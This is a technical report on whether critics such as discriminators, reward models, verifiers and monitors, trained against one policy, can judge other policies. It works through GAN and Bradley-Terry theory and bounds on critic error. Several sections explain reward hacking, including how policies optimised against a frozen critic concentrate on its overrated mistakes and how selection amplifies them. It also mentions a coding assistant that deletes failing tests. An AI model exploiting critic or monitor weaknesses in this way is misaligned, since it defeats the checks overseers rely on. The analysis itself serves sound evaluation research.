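# Whether a critic trained against one policy can judge policies it never faced

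## Policies, critics and the question

Engineers often train machine-learning models in pairs. One model produces outputs, such as pictures, replies to a question or robot movements, and the other scores them. The scores determine how the first model changes. Image generators made the method famous in the 2010s, and developers of language models now use similar methods. After training, the scoring model can be used to sort or filter another model's answers, or to monitor a deployed system. It is not obvious that it is suited to these uses, because many of its training examples came from a single model.

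### Policies and critics

A policy is a model that, given an input, assigns a probability to each output it might produce. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, where the outputs are usually actions. A language model is also a policy because, for a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible text $y$. Sampling from those probabilities produces a reply. Training changes the probabilities, so a single training run passes through thousands of slightly different policies. Engineers save some of these as checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run count as two policies, however similar they are.

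A critic is a learned model that scores or classifies a policy's outputs. Four kinds recur in this report. A discriminator distinguishes a policy's outputs from reference data. For example, it might estimate the probability that a portrait is a real photograph rather than the output of an image generator. A reward model produces the score used as reward when training a policy. Given two drafts of a letter of complaint, it should give a higher score to the one people would rather send. A verifier checks whether an output is correct, for instance whether a worked algebra problem ends in the right answer. A monitor checks a model for unwanted behaviour during training or deployment, and might flag a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program.

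Usage is looser than these definitions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "verifier" as another name for a reward model, and a verifier's output can serve as a reward. Discriminators and verifiers differ more clearly in their training labels. Discriminators learn from origin labels, which record where an output came from, while verifiers learn from truth labels, which record whether an output is good or correct, regardless of its source.

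Reinforcement learning also has an older use of "critic" that can cause confusion. In actor-critic methods the critic is a value function, which gives the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, write it as $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t \mid s_t = s]$. For a language model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the probability that the model's own continuation of a half-written answer will succeed (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *TPPO*). Suppose a strong model correctly completes a certain half-written proof nine times in ten and a weak model once in ten. The correct values are 0.9 and 0.1, so a value function fitted to the strong model will be badly off for the weak one even if it hasn't misjudged the proof. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*,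 call this a coupling dilemma, since the value function needs retraining whenever the policy changes. To address it, they give the value function a record of the questions that a policy has got right and wrong, while Faccio and colleagues give it the policy's parameters. An ordinary value function's failure on a new policy therefore follows from its definition. The question here concerns judges of quality, for which a finished proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. It is still necessary to check which kind a critic is, because some critics that score a solution step by step learn whether each step is correct, while others learn the chance of reaching the right answer from there, which makes them value functions.

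### The co-training loop

Co-training means updating critic and policy in alternation. One round runs as follows.

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs.
2. The training program updates the critic on those outputs, along with whatever its labels require, such as real photographs for a discriminator.
3. The policy produces fresh outputs, and the critic scores them.
4. The training program updates the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

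The next round starts from the changed policy.

The details of joint training vary, including the order of updates. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on mathematics, updating the policy first and then the reward model. The policy writes several solutions to a question, the reward model scores each one using a reference answer, and the update favours solutions that score above the group's average. For the reward model's update, a rule-based checker picks a solution that it accepts as correct, a helper language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the update pushes the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. Hong and colleagues rely on the checker because the answers it accepts are usually right (345 of 360 on a test set), although it missed 204 other right answers. The wrong examples come from the helper,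 so none of the policy's own mistakes enters the reward model's updates during the loop, although the reward model's earlier training did include genuine errors from eleven language models. Training a critic alongside a policy therefore doesn't always mean training it on that policy's mistakes.

The usual alternative to co-training is to train a reward model once and then freeze it. A policy trained against a frozen critic may drift towards outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Co-training is meant to correct the critic as this happens. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model after each change to the policy, to keep it accurate on the newest policy's responses. This objective does not include accuracy on other policies, so any such accuracy would be a by-product.

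### The simplest loop

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is co-training in its barest form. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it with a comparison to counterfeiters and police, each side improving under pressure from the other. The policy is a generator, $G$, and the critic is a discriminator, $D$. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the program already has the origin of every picture on record. The two networks play for a single quantity:

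$$\min_{G}\max_{D} V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is an item of real data, say a photograph, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution it comes from. $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the picture the generator makes from them. $D(x)$ and $D(G(z))$ are the discriminator's estimates of the probability that each picture is real. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over draws, and $V$ is the discriminator's payoff.

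Both logarithms are at most zero, so $V$ cannot exceed 0. A discriminator that gives real pictures a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0 brings $V$ close to that limit. One that returns ½ for everything gets $2\log\tfrac{1}{2}$, about −1.39. $\max_D$ selects the discriminator with the highest $V$ against a given generator, and $\min_G$ selects the generator that makes this maximum as low as possible. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with a maximisation inside a minimisation.

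In practice nobody completes the inner maximisation. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it would take too much computation, and on a finite set of pictures it would lead to overfitting, where the discriminator fits the particular examples rather than the general pattern. Their program takes $k$ update steps on the discriminator (they used $k = 1$), each with a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, then draws new random numbers and takes one step on the generator. They also changed the generator's goal to maximising $\log D(G(z))$, because early fakes are so easy to reject that the original formula gives the generator almost no direction. The discriminator stays near its best under this schedule as long as the generator changes slowly. If the generator trains too long between discriminator updates, it can collapse and turn many different $z$ into the same picture.

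The discriminator therefore stays near the best response to the current generator, and the formula for that best response contains the generator's probabilities. Ideally, training continues until the discriminator does no better than guessing, at which point Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, describe the generator as having won. The two senses of "critic" are related. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, show that a GAN can be viewed as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. However, a discriminator scores finished pictures, not how well a policy is likely to do.

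### Four kinds of unseen policy

An unseen policy is one whose outputs were not in the critic's training data. This definition covers very different cases. For example, developers might co-train a verifier with a language model on mathematics and then want to use the verifier elsewhere.

The mildest case is a later checkpoint of the same run. For example, the developers might stop updating the verifier at step 1,000 and apply it to the policy at step 2,000. The later policy will still share much of the earlier one's phrasing and many of its typical errors.

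The next case is a policy trained separately from the same starting model, perhaps with different data or only a different random seed. It inherits the same knowledge and turns of phrase, but its separate training may have introduced errors that never arose in the verifier's run.

A policy from another model family, or a more capable one, differs even more from the policy the verifier was trained on. Liu and colleagues observe that Meta's Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Alibaba's Qwen models write at greater length. A more capable policy poses a separate problem because its remaining errors may be subtler than any in the verifier's training data, and its correct solutions may use methods the verifier has never had to score.

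The hardest policy for a frozen critic to judge is one trained to score well with it. A model from another family also produces outputs unlike the critic's training data, but those differences are unrelated to the critic's weaknesses. Training against the critic pushes the policy towards whatever the critic overrates, so a flaw that affects one ordinary output in a million can come to affect most of the policy's outputs. The critic's average accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that it can judge such a policy.

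This order is a rule of thumb. A checkpoint from very late in a run may be further from the critic's data than a separately trained model that has barely changed from their common starting point. The cases can also overlap. If the run continues with the frozen verifier supplying the reward, the later checkpoint is also a policy trained to score well with that verifier.

### Three jobs for a critic

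The answer also depends on how the critic is used. It may rank several outputs for the same input, as in best-of-N sampling, where a policy generates N answers and the user receives the one the critic scores highest. It may accept or reject single outputs by comparing each score with a threshold. Or it may supply the reward for training. A critic can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, even when the policy stays the same.

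Ranking and accepting come apart because of how most reward models learn. The standard training loss for pairs of answers, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Add 5 to every score on one prompt and the loss stays the same. Suppose that on one question the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one 1, and on another the right answer scores −1 and the wrong one −3. The ranking is perfect, yet no single threshold accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones. Liu and colleagues accordingly advise reading such scores as relative signals unless someone has checked their calibration. The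 converse failure is simpler. A verifier that returns a flawless yes or no has nothing to offer when the task is to choose the better of two correct proofs.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when its reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The reward model may have too little reward variance, the spread of its scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If those outputs all score about the same, the policy has almost no gradient to follow. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −⅓, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still train a policy quickly if it scores one good output far above the rest. Reward variance does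 not matter for best-of-N sampling, where a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth, then compressed its scores while keeping their order, which gave a perfect ranker with a variance of 0.111. A reward model trained entirely on the starting policy's outputs ranked only 66% of that policy's pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The perfect ranker raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. The experiment does not suggest that accuracy is harmful, because the perfect ranker was built to demonstrate this effect. With long enough training, reward hacking can also reduce a less accurate reward model's advantage.

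Ordinary reward models show the same split. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 of them on a benchmark of ranking accuracy and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, but results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Lineage here means the model from which the critic was built, which is not quite the same as the policy that supplied its training data. Different lineages can still be closely related. One such pairing combined a Tulu policy with a reward model built on Llama Instruct, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of both descend from the same base model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports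 that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not reliably lead to a better-trained policy.

Another of Razin and colleagues' theorems matters more for a critic used with a new policy, because it shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and two reward models each give a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that already produces the favoured answer now and then will learn fast. A policy of equal average quality that almost never produces it gets the same score for practically every attempt and hardly improves, though it may learn fast from the other reward model. In experiments with four public reward models and starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families, the best reward model did change from one policy to the next.

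## What an ideal critic trained against one policy computes

An ideal critic has unlimited data and capacity, and enough time to finish training against one fixed policy. No real critic meets these conditions, but the ideal case separates two reasons why a critic might fail on a new policy. Its training may have fallen short of the target, or the target itself may have depended on the old policy. A discriminator's target does depend on the policy, and a few lines of algebra show how.

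### The best discriminator for a fixed policy

Write $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the probability density of output $x$ in the reference data and $p_{\text{policy}}(x)$ for its density under the policy. With the policy fixed, the discriminator's payoff in the GAN game is one integral over all possible outputs:

$$V = \int \Big[\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big) \Big]\, dx$$

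Assume, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* does, that $D$ can take any value at one output regardless of its values elsewhere. The largest integral then comes from making the bracket as large as possible at each $x$ separately. Call the two densities at that point $a$ and $b$, and the discriminator's output $y$. The bracket is $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, and its slope is $a/y - b/(1-y)$. The slope is positive for small $y$, negative for large $y$, and zero where $a(1-y) = by$, which gives $y = a/(a+b)$. Hence the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved:

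$$D^{*}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}$$

If the reference data contain a kind of picture three times as often as the policy produces it, the best discriminator $D^{*}$ returns ¾ for that picture. Its log-odds, $\log D^{*} - \log(1-D^{*})$, equal the logarithm of the density ratio $p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{policy}}$. This ratio doesn't measure quality, so an output scores well if this particular policy produces it less often than it appears in the reference data.

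The formula doesn't determine the discriminator's value for outputs that neither source ever produces. Both densities are zero there, so the value doesn't affect the training objective. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls the discriminator's behaviour at such points undefined. This does no harm while the critic judges the policy it trained with, but an unseen policy may place much of its output there. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), a detector trained on one GAN's pictures did well on other GANs, but its accuracy fell to 50–55% on some diffusion models, a different kind of image generator, because it classified most of their pictures as real. The formula doesn't predict this bias towards "real", which depends on the network's design and training settings.

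### The language-model version

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a form of this game to language models. They trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, whose text they could collect but whose probabilities they could not see. The critic starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score. For each prompt, it scores one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. The teacher's answer is always labeled as preferred, even when the student's is better.

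Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the best score for this loss. Let $\tau(y\mid x)$ be the teacher's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the student's. If the set of possible answers is finite, both models give every answer some probability, and the critic can assign any scores at all, then

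$$R^{*}(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

The proof takes two answers at a time. Answers $i$ and $j$ meet in two ways: the teacher writes $i$ and the student $j$, with probability $\tau_i\pi_j$, or the teacher writes $j$ and the student $i$, with probability $\tau_j\pi_i$. Let $d$ be the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$. The first kind of meeting pushes $d$ up, the second pushes it down, and the loss from the pair is lowest where

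$$e^{d} = \frac{\tau_i\,\pi_j}{\tau_j\,\pi_i}$$

The log density ratio satisfies this condition for every pair at once, so no other set of scores can achieve a lower loss. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged.

The best Bradley-Terry score equals the log-odds of the best discriminator up to that constant, so the choice of loss barely matters in the ideal case, though it does matter in practice. When Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with each loss, the Bradley-Terry version scored 48.9 on their main test and the ordinary classification version scored 47.9, with GPT-4o as the judge.

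### Two policies, two ideal critics

Both formulas have the policy in the denominator, so the ideal critic changes with the policy. For example, suppose each answer to a prompt is good, wrong or a refusal. Policies P and Q give good answers equally often, but P's failures are mostly wrong answers and Q's are mostly refusals.

| Answer | Reference | Policy P | Policy Q | Ideal critic against P | Ideal critic against Q |
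|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Refusing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

P's critic scores refusals above wrong answers, while Q's critic scores wrong answers far above refusals. P refuses just as often as the reference does, so P's critic gives exactly ½ to refusals, which make up 70% of Q's output.

These differences affect the critics' accuracy. To measure it, we take equal numbers of outputs from the reference and from a policy, and label each output by whether the critic's score is above or below ½, choosing the label at random when the score is exactly ½. P's critic is right 75% of the time on P and 60% on Q. Q's critic is right 80% of the time on Q and 50% on P, which is no better than guessing. Each critic is the best possible discriminator for its own policy, so its lower accuracy on the other policy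 is not due to an error in training.

How much this matters depends on how the critic is used. Both critics rank good answers first, so in best-of-N sampling either would pick a good answer if the candidates included one. If all the candidates were failures, P's critic would pick a refusal and Q's would pick a wrong answer, a difference that would matter a great deal to a user asking about drug doses.

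An ideal critic can even rank good answers last. Suppose a third policy, R, does better than the reference, giving good answers with probability 0.9, wrong answers with probability 0.05 and refusals with probability 0.05. Its ideal critic scores good answers 0.44, wrong ones 0.80 and refusals 0.67, because R produces good answers more often than the reference does and the other two less often. Used as a reward, these scores would push R back towards the reference's error rate, as imitation requires. Using them to choose among another model's answers would be worse than choosing at random.

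Real critics trained against closely related policies differ much less. Ma and colleagues compared the final critics from two training runs that began from the same starting point. One critic had learned only from its student's newest answers, while the other had also learned from a stored pool of older ones. Both critics were given the same eight answers to each of 128 new prompts, and their rankings correlated at 0.80 on average. This agreement is substantial but well short of complete, and it comes from a single pair of critics whose students had much in common.

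### When the policy matches the reference

If training succeeds completely, $p_{\text{policy}} = p_{\text{ref}}$ and the best discriminator returns ½ for every output. The Bradley-Terry score is then the same for every answer to a prompt. The discriminator's payoff falls to −1.39, the same as for constant guessing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest payoff the best discriminator can have, and that it occurs only when the two distributions match. Arora and colleagues note that ½ remains the best output at a match if any other concave function replaces the logarithm.

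Perfect co-training would produce an excellent policy and a critic that returns ½ everywhere, which is useless for judging policy Q or any other. The critic may still contain features from earlier rounds that could separate good answers from bad, but the loss no longer rewards keeping them. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) says that such a discriminator doesn't have to retain any meaningful representations. A later section covers what a ½ output proves about the policy.

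Actual discriminators seldom end up like this, and the reason doesn't help them judge new policies. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that training sets of real and generated pictures will have no picture in common, even if both come from exactly the same distribution. A flexible enough network can therefore give 1 to every real picture in training and 0 to every generated one, and the loss rewards this. On two simple synthetic distributions, their trained discriminator was quite different from the ideal one, even with a larger sample. A discriminator's confidence late in training may therefore reflect a real difference between policy and reference, or only a fit to the particular examples.

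### Origin labels and truth labels

Everything so far follows from origin labels, which have the great advantage of taking no extra work to produce. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses them where expert answers are plentiful and automatic checkers are scarce, as with highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange. It trains a critic alongside the policy to tell the expert's answers from the policy's.

Truth labels lead to a different target, and the same algebra gives it. Let $t$ be the probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct. The policy produces the answer with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, so correct examples of it arrive at rate $a = \pi t$ and incorrect ones at rate $b = \pi(1-t)$. The best output is again $a/(a+b)$:

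$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi(1-t)} = t$$

The policy cancels out of an ideal critic's score for an answer. In the three-answer example, with refusals counted as incorrect, a critic with truth labels should score the answers 1, 0 and 0 whether its data came from P or from Q. The policy affects only how many examples of each answer the critic sees, which is few for an answer the policy rarely gives and none for one it never gives.

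Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the inputs to a classifier change, while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a reassuring result about it. Suppose that the true rule is one the critic could represent. Then ordinary training on the old data, with no adjustment for the new, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. With $n$ labelled examples and some technical conditions, the excess loss on the new data is at most of the order of

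$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

if one leaves out a logarithmic factor. $\mathcal{I}_S$ is the Fisher information of the old data, a matrix that measures how precisely those data pin down each of the critic's parameters. $\mathcal{I}_T$ is the same for the new data, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The result is large when judging the new policy depends on parameters that the old policy's outputs barely constrained.

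For a critic with one separate parameter per kind of answer, and labels that are occasionally wrong, the trace is the sum, over kinds of answer, of the new policy's probability divided by the old one's. Moving from P to Q gives $0.2/0.2 + 0.1/0.7 + 0.7/0.1$, or about 8.1, while staying with P gives 3. The critic would therefore need about 2.7 times as many labels to get the same guarantee on Q as on P. The increase comes from refusals, which P seldom produced. This problem is much milder than having the wrong target, because more data from P would eventually fix it.

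The guarantee depends on the critic being able to represent the true rule. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models come close to this. When a critic cannot represent the rule, training can only find an approximation, and the training policy determines how much each error adds to the loss. The best approximation for P's outputs may then be a poor one for Q's. It can help to weight each training example by how much more often Q produces it than P does, if these ratios are known and not too large.

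### How the policy gets back in

Size alone does not protect a critic from shortcuts. Suppose policy P's wrong algebra solutions are always long and its right ones are always short. A critic that measures length and a critic that checks the algebra will agree on every output P produces, so no amount of P's data can distinguish them. In the formula above, $\mathcal{I}_S$ has no inverse because P's data contain no information about which rule is right. If policy Q's wrong solutions are short, the critic that measures length will misjudge them, even though all its training labels were correct.

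A critic can use authorship as a shortcut. In *Cooper*, a helper model writes all the wrong solutions, so the reward model could meet its training objective just as well by recognising the helper's wording as by checking the mathematics. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their training data to avoid this. They warn that marking all expert text positive and all policy text negative teaches a critic to recognise style. Their positive examples are the expert's solutions plus any policy solutions that reach the same final answer. Their negative examples are the policy's other solutions plus expert solutions with inserted errors. Because both sets contain text from the expert and the policy, authorship alone is a much weaker clue.

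Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the final answer is an imperfect truth label, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Using the resulting critic to choose among 16 solutions still raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. That gain reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the labelling contributed.

Some labels that seem to record only whether a step is correct also depend on the policy used to produce them. To train critics that score a solution step by step, developers often let a model finish the solution several times from a given step and see whether it reaches the right answer. In a common version, the step counts as correct if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Suppose a strong model recovers from a certain bad step one time in four. At least one of its eight attempts will succeed with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, so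 the bad step gets the label "correct" 90% of the time. If a weak model succeeds from a good step only one time in ten, that step gets the label "incorrect" 43% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) traces this noise mainly to the limits of the model that completes the solutions.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often such labels agree with human judgement. They used seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters as completers. The labels matched human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the larger models did no better. They then used another model to discard successes that came from correcting the step being labelled, and let the critic revise labels it strongly disagreed with. They tested the critics on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first error in a solution and uses an F1 score that combines accuracy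 on solutions with and without errors. A critic trained on the raw labels had an average F1 of 30.4, and the two repairs raised it to 57.4, which suggests that much of what the first critic had learned was about the completer.

Reward models are usually trained from human preferences by having the policy write two answers and a person pick one. Answers $i$ and $j$ are compared with probability proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$, whichever one the person picks, so the policy's probabilities cancel from the condition for that pair. This leaves $e^{d}$ equal to the odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$, which for a single pair is as good as a truth label.

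Problems arise when no single set of scores can fit the preferences for every pair of answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three answers, A, B and C. One person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any set of scores must misrepresent some of these preferences, and the loss gives most weight to the pairs that the policy produces most often. If nearly all of the policy's answers are B, the best scores put A above B and B above C. If nearly all are C, they put B above C and C above A. The two resulting reward models rank A and C in opposite orders, even though both were trained on unlimited data labeled by the same three people.

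Munos and colleagues proved that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the best reward model depends on the policy that wrote the answers. That model is guaranteed to be right only about each answer's average win rate against that policy. How often this matters depends on how people choose. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence of cyclic preferences in human data, while Munos and colleagues say it has long been debated whether individuals have them. Their example shows that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does, and reward models usually learn from groups. This problem does not arise for arithmetic answers, since a right answer beats a wrong one whoever is choosing.

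One remedy is a critic that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. Its ideal output is the proportion of people who prefer the first, which doesn't depend on how either answer was produced. Munos and colleagues add that with limited data or an imperfect model, the policy that produced the training answers matters again, because the prediction is most accurate for the kinds of answers that are common in the training data.

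## How accuracy on one policy bounds accuracy on another

A frozen critic always gives the same output the same score, and with truth labels, the correct verdict on that output doesn't depend on which policy produced it. The critic's error rate on a new policy can therefore change only because that policy produces outputs at different frequencies, which makes it possible to calculate a worst-case error rate. This calculation doesn't work for discriminators trained on origin labels, because the correct label for an output depends on which policy produced it.

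### The coverage bound

Take one prompt, and let $e(y)$ be 1 if the critic misjudges answer $y$ and 0 if it judges it correctly. The critic's error rate on a policy is the sum of $e(y)$ weighted by the policy's probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities gives

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; C\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e(y)$$

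where $C$ is the largest value of the density ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ over all answers. The new error rate is therefore at most $C$ times the old one. A small $C$ means that the old policy has good coverage of the new one.

Suppose a verifier is wrong about 2% of the old policy's algebra solutions, and these are exactly the solutions that divide by something that might be zero. The new policy does this in 30% of its solutions. It therefore produces such solutions 0.30/0.02 = 15 times as often as the old policy, and all others about 0.71 times as often, so $C$ is 15 and the new error rate can be at most 15 × 2% = 30%. The error rate reaches this bound here, even though the verifier is no worse at judging any particular solution.

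If the verifier's mistakes had instead been spread evenly over all kinds of solution, its error rate on the new policy would still be 2%. Both verifiers have the same accuracy on the old policy, so that figure alone can't be used to tell them apart. The figure is also only an estimate. A verifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 test solutions could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With $C = 15$, this guarantees only that its error rate on the new policy is below 4.5%.

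The largest ratio may come from one freak output, so theorists often use an average instead. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with scores between 0 and 1. The reward model's average error on the new policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the old policy}}$$

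In the algebra example, the average squared ratio is 5, so the bound is √5 × √0.02, or about 32%, close to the true 30%. This bound is weaker than the first for very accurate critics because it takes the square root of the error rate. With one mistake in 10,000 outputs and the same ratios, it gives 2.2%, compared with 0.15% from the first bound. Tang and colleagues also show that the ratio factor, √5 here, is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. A verifier moved from school algebra to olympiad problems can therefore lose accuracy even if the policy stays the same.

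### Outputs the old policy never produced

Neither bound holds if the new policy produces something the old one never does, because the ratio then has a zero in its denominator. If 30% of the new policy's solutions use a method the old policy never uses, a verifier could be perfect on the old policy and wrong about all of that 30%.

Language models avoid this case in theory, since they give every possible text some probability, but that probability can be tiny. If a new policy makes each word of a 200-word answer 10% more likely than the old policy did, the whole answer becomes 1.1²⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 190 million times. The old policy's probability for it can then be at most one in 190 million, so the critic has almost certainly never seen it. Mixing several policies' outputs into the training data, as replay pools do, limits $C$ to at most 10 for a policy that supplied a tenth of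 the data.

A huge $C$ removes the guarantee, but the critic may still do reasonably well. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how often a reward model trained on English summaries picked the better of two summaries. Its accuracy fell only from 72.3% in English to 65.7% after they machine-translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, even though the bound gives no useful guarantee for such a shift. They suspect that the model's earlier training on many languages helped. It also matters that nobody had chosen the translations for their high scores.

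### Why a small KL is not enough

Developers usually keep a policy close to its starting point by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's outputs, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It can be small even when the largest ratio, $C$, is enormous. Suppose the new policy behaves like the old one 99% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer, to which the old policy gave a probability of one in a billion. By a formula in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the KL is about 0.15 nats, yet $C$ is 10 million. In the algebra example, the KL is larger, 0.58 nats, but $C$ is only 15.

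If a critic only outputs yes or no, the odd answer can raise its error rate by at most one percentage point, because that answer makes up 1% of the policy's output. A score with no upper limit can do more harm. If the critic gives that answer a score of a million, the policy's average score rises by 10,000. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the scores of the old policy's outputs have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially. In those cases, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the old policy, with no gain in true quality.

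When scores are light-tailed, a small KL limits the rise in average score. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that their score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense. Producing the best example they found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

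### What selection does to a critic's mistakes

Choosing outputs by the critic's own score favours those it overrates. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are wrong but score above every right answer, and the rest are right. In best-of-100 sampling, the chance that at least one of the wrong answers is among the candidates is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and whenever one is there, the critic picks it. The chance is about 10% with 10 candidates and over 99% with 500. If the wrong answers scored no differently from the right ones, best-of-100 would return a wrong answer just 1% of the time. How much harm the errors do under selection therefore depends mainly on whether they occur among the highest scores.

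Best-of-$n$ sampling can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so $C$ is at most $n$. Training on the critic's score has no such fixed limit. If the training objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the critic's score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilting of the old policy. The density ratio is now largest for whatever the critic scores highest, including anything it overrates. Suppose one kind of wrong answer makes up 0.1% of the old policy's output and scores 5 points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$ it grows to 13% of the new policy's output, and with $\beta = 0.5$ to 96%.

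A more powerful optimiser can therefore do more damage with the same critic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system pursuing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe.

### Overoptimisation measured

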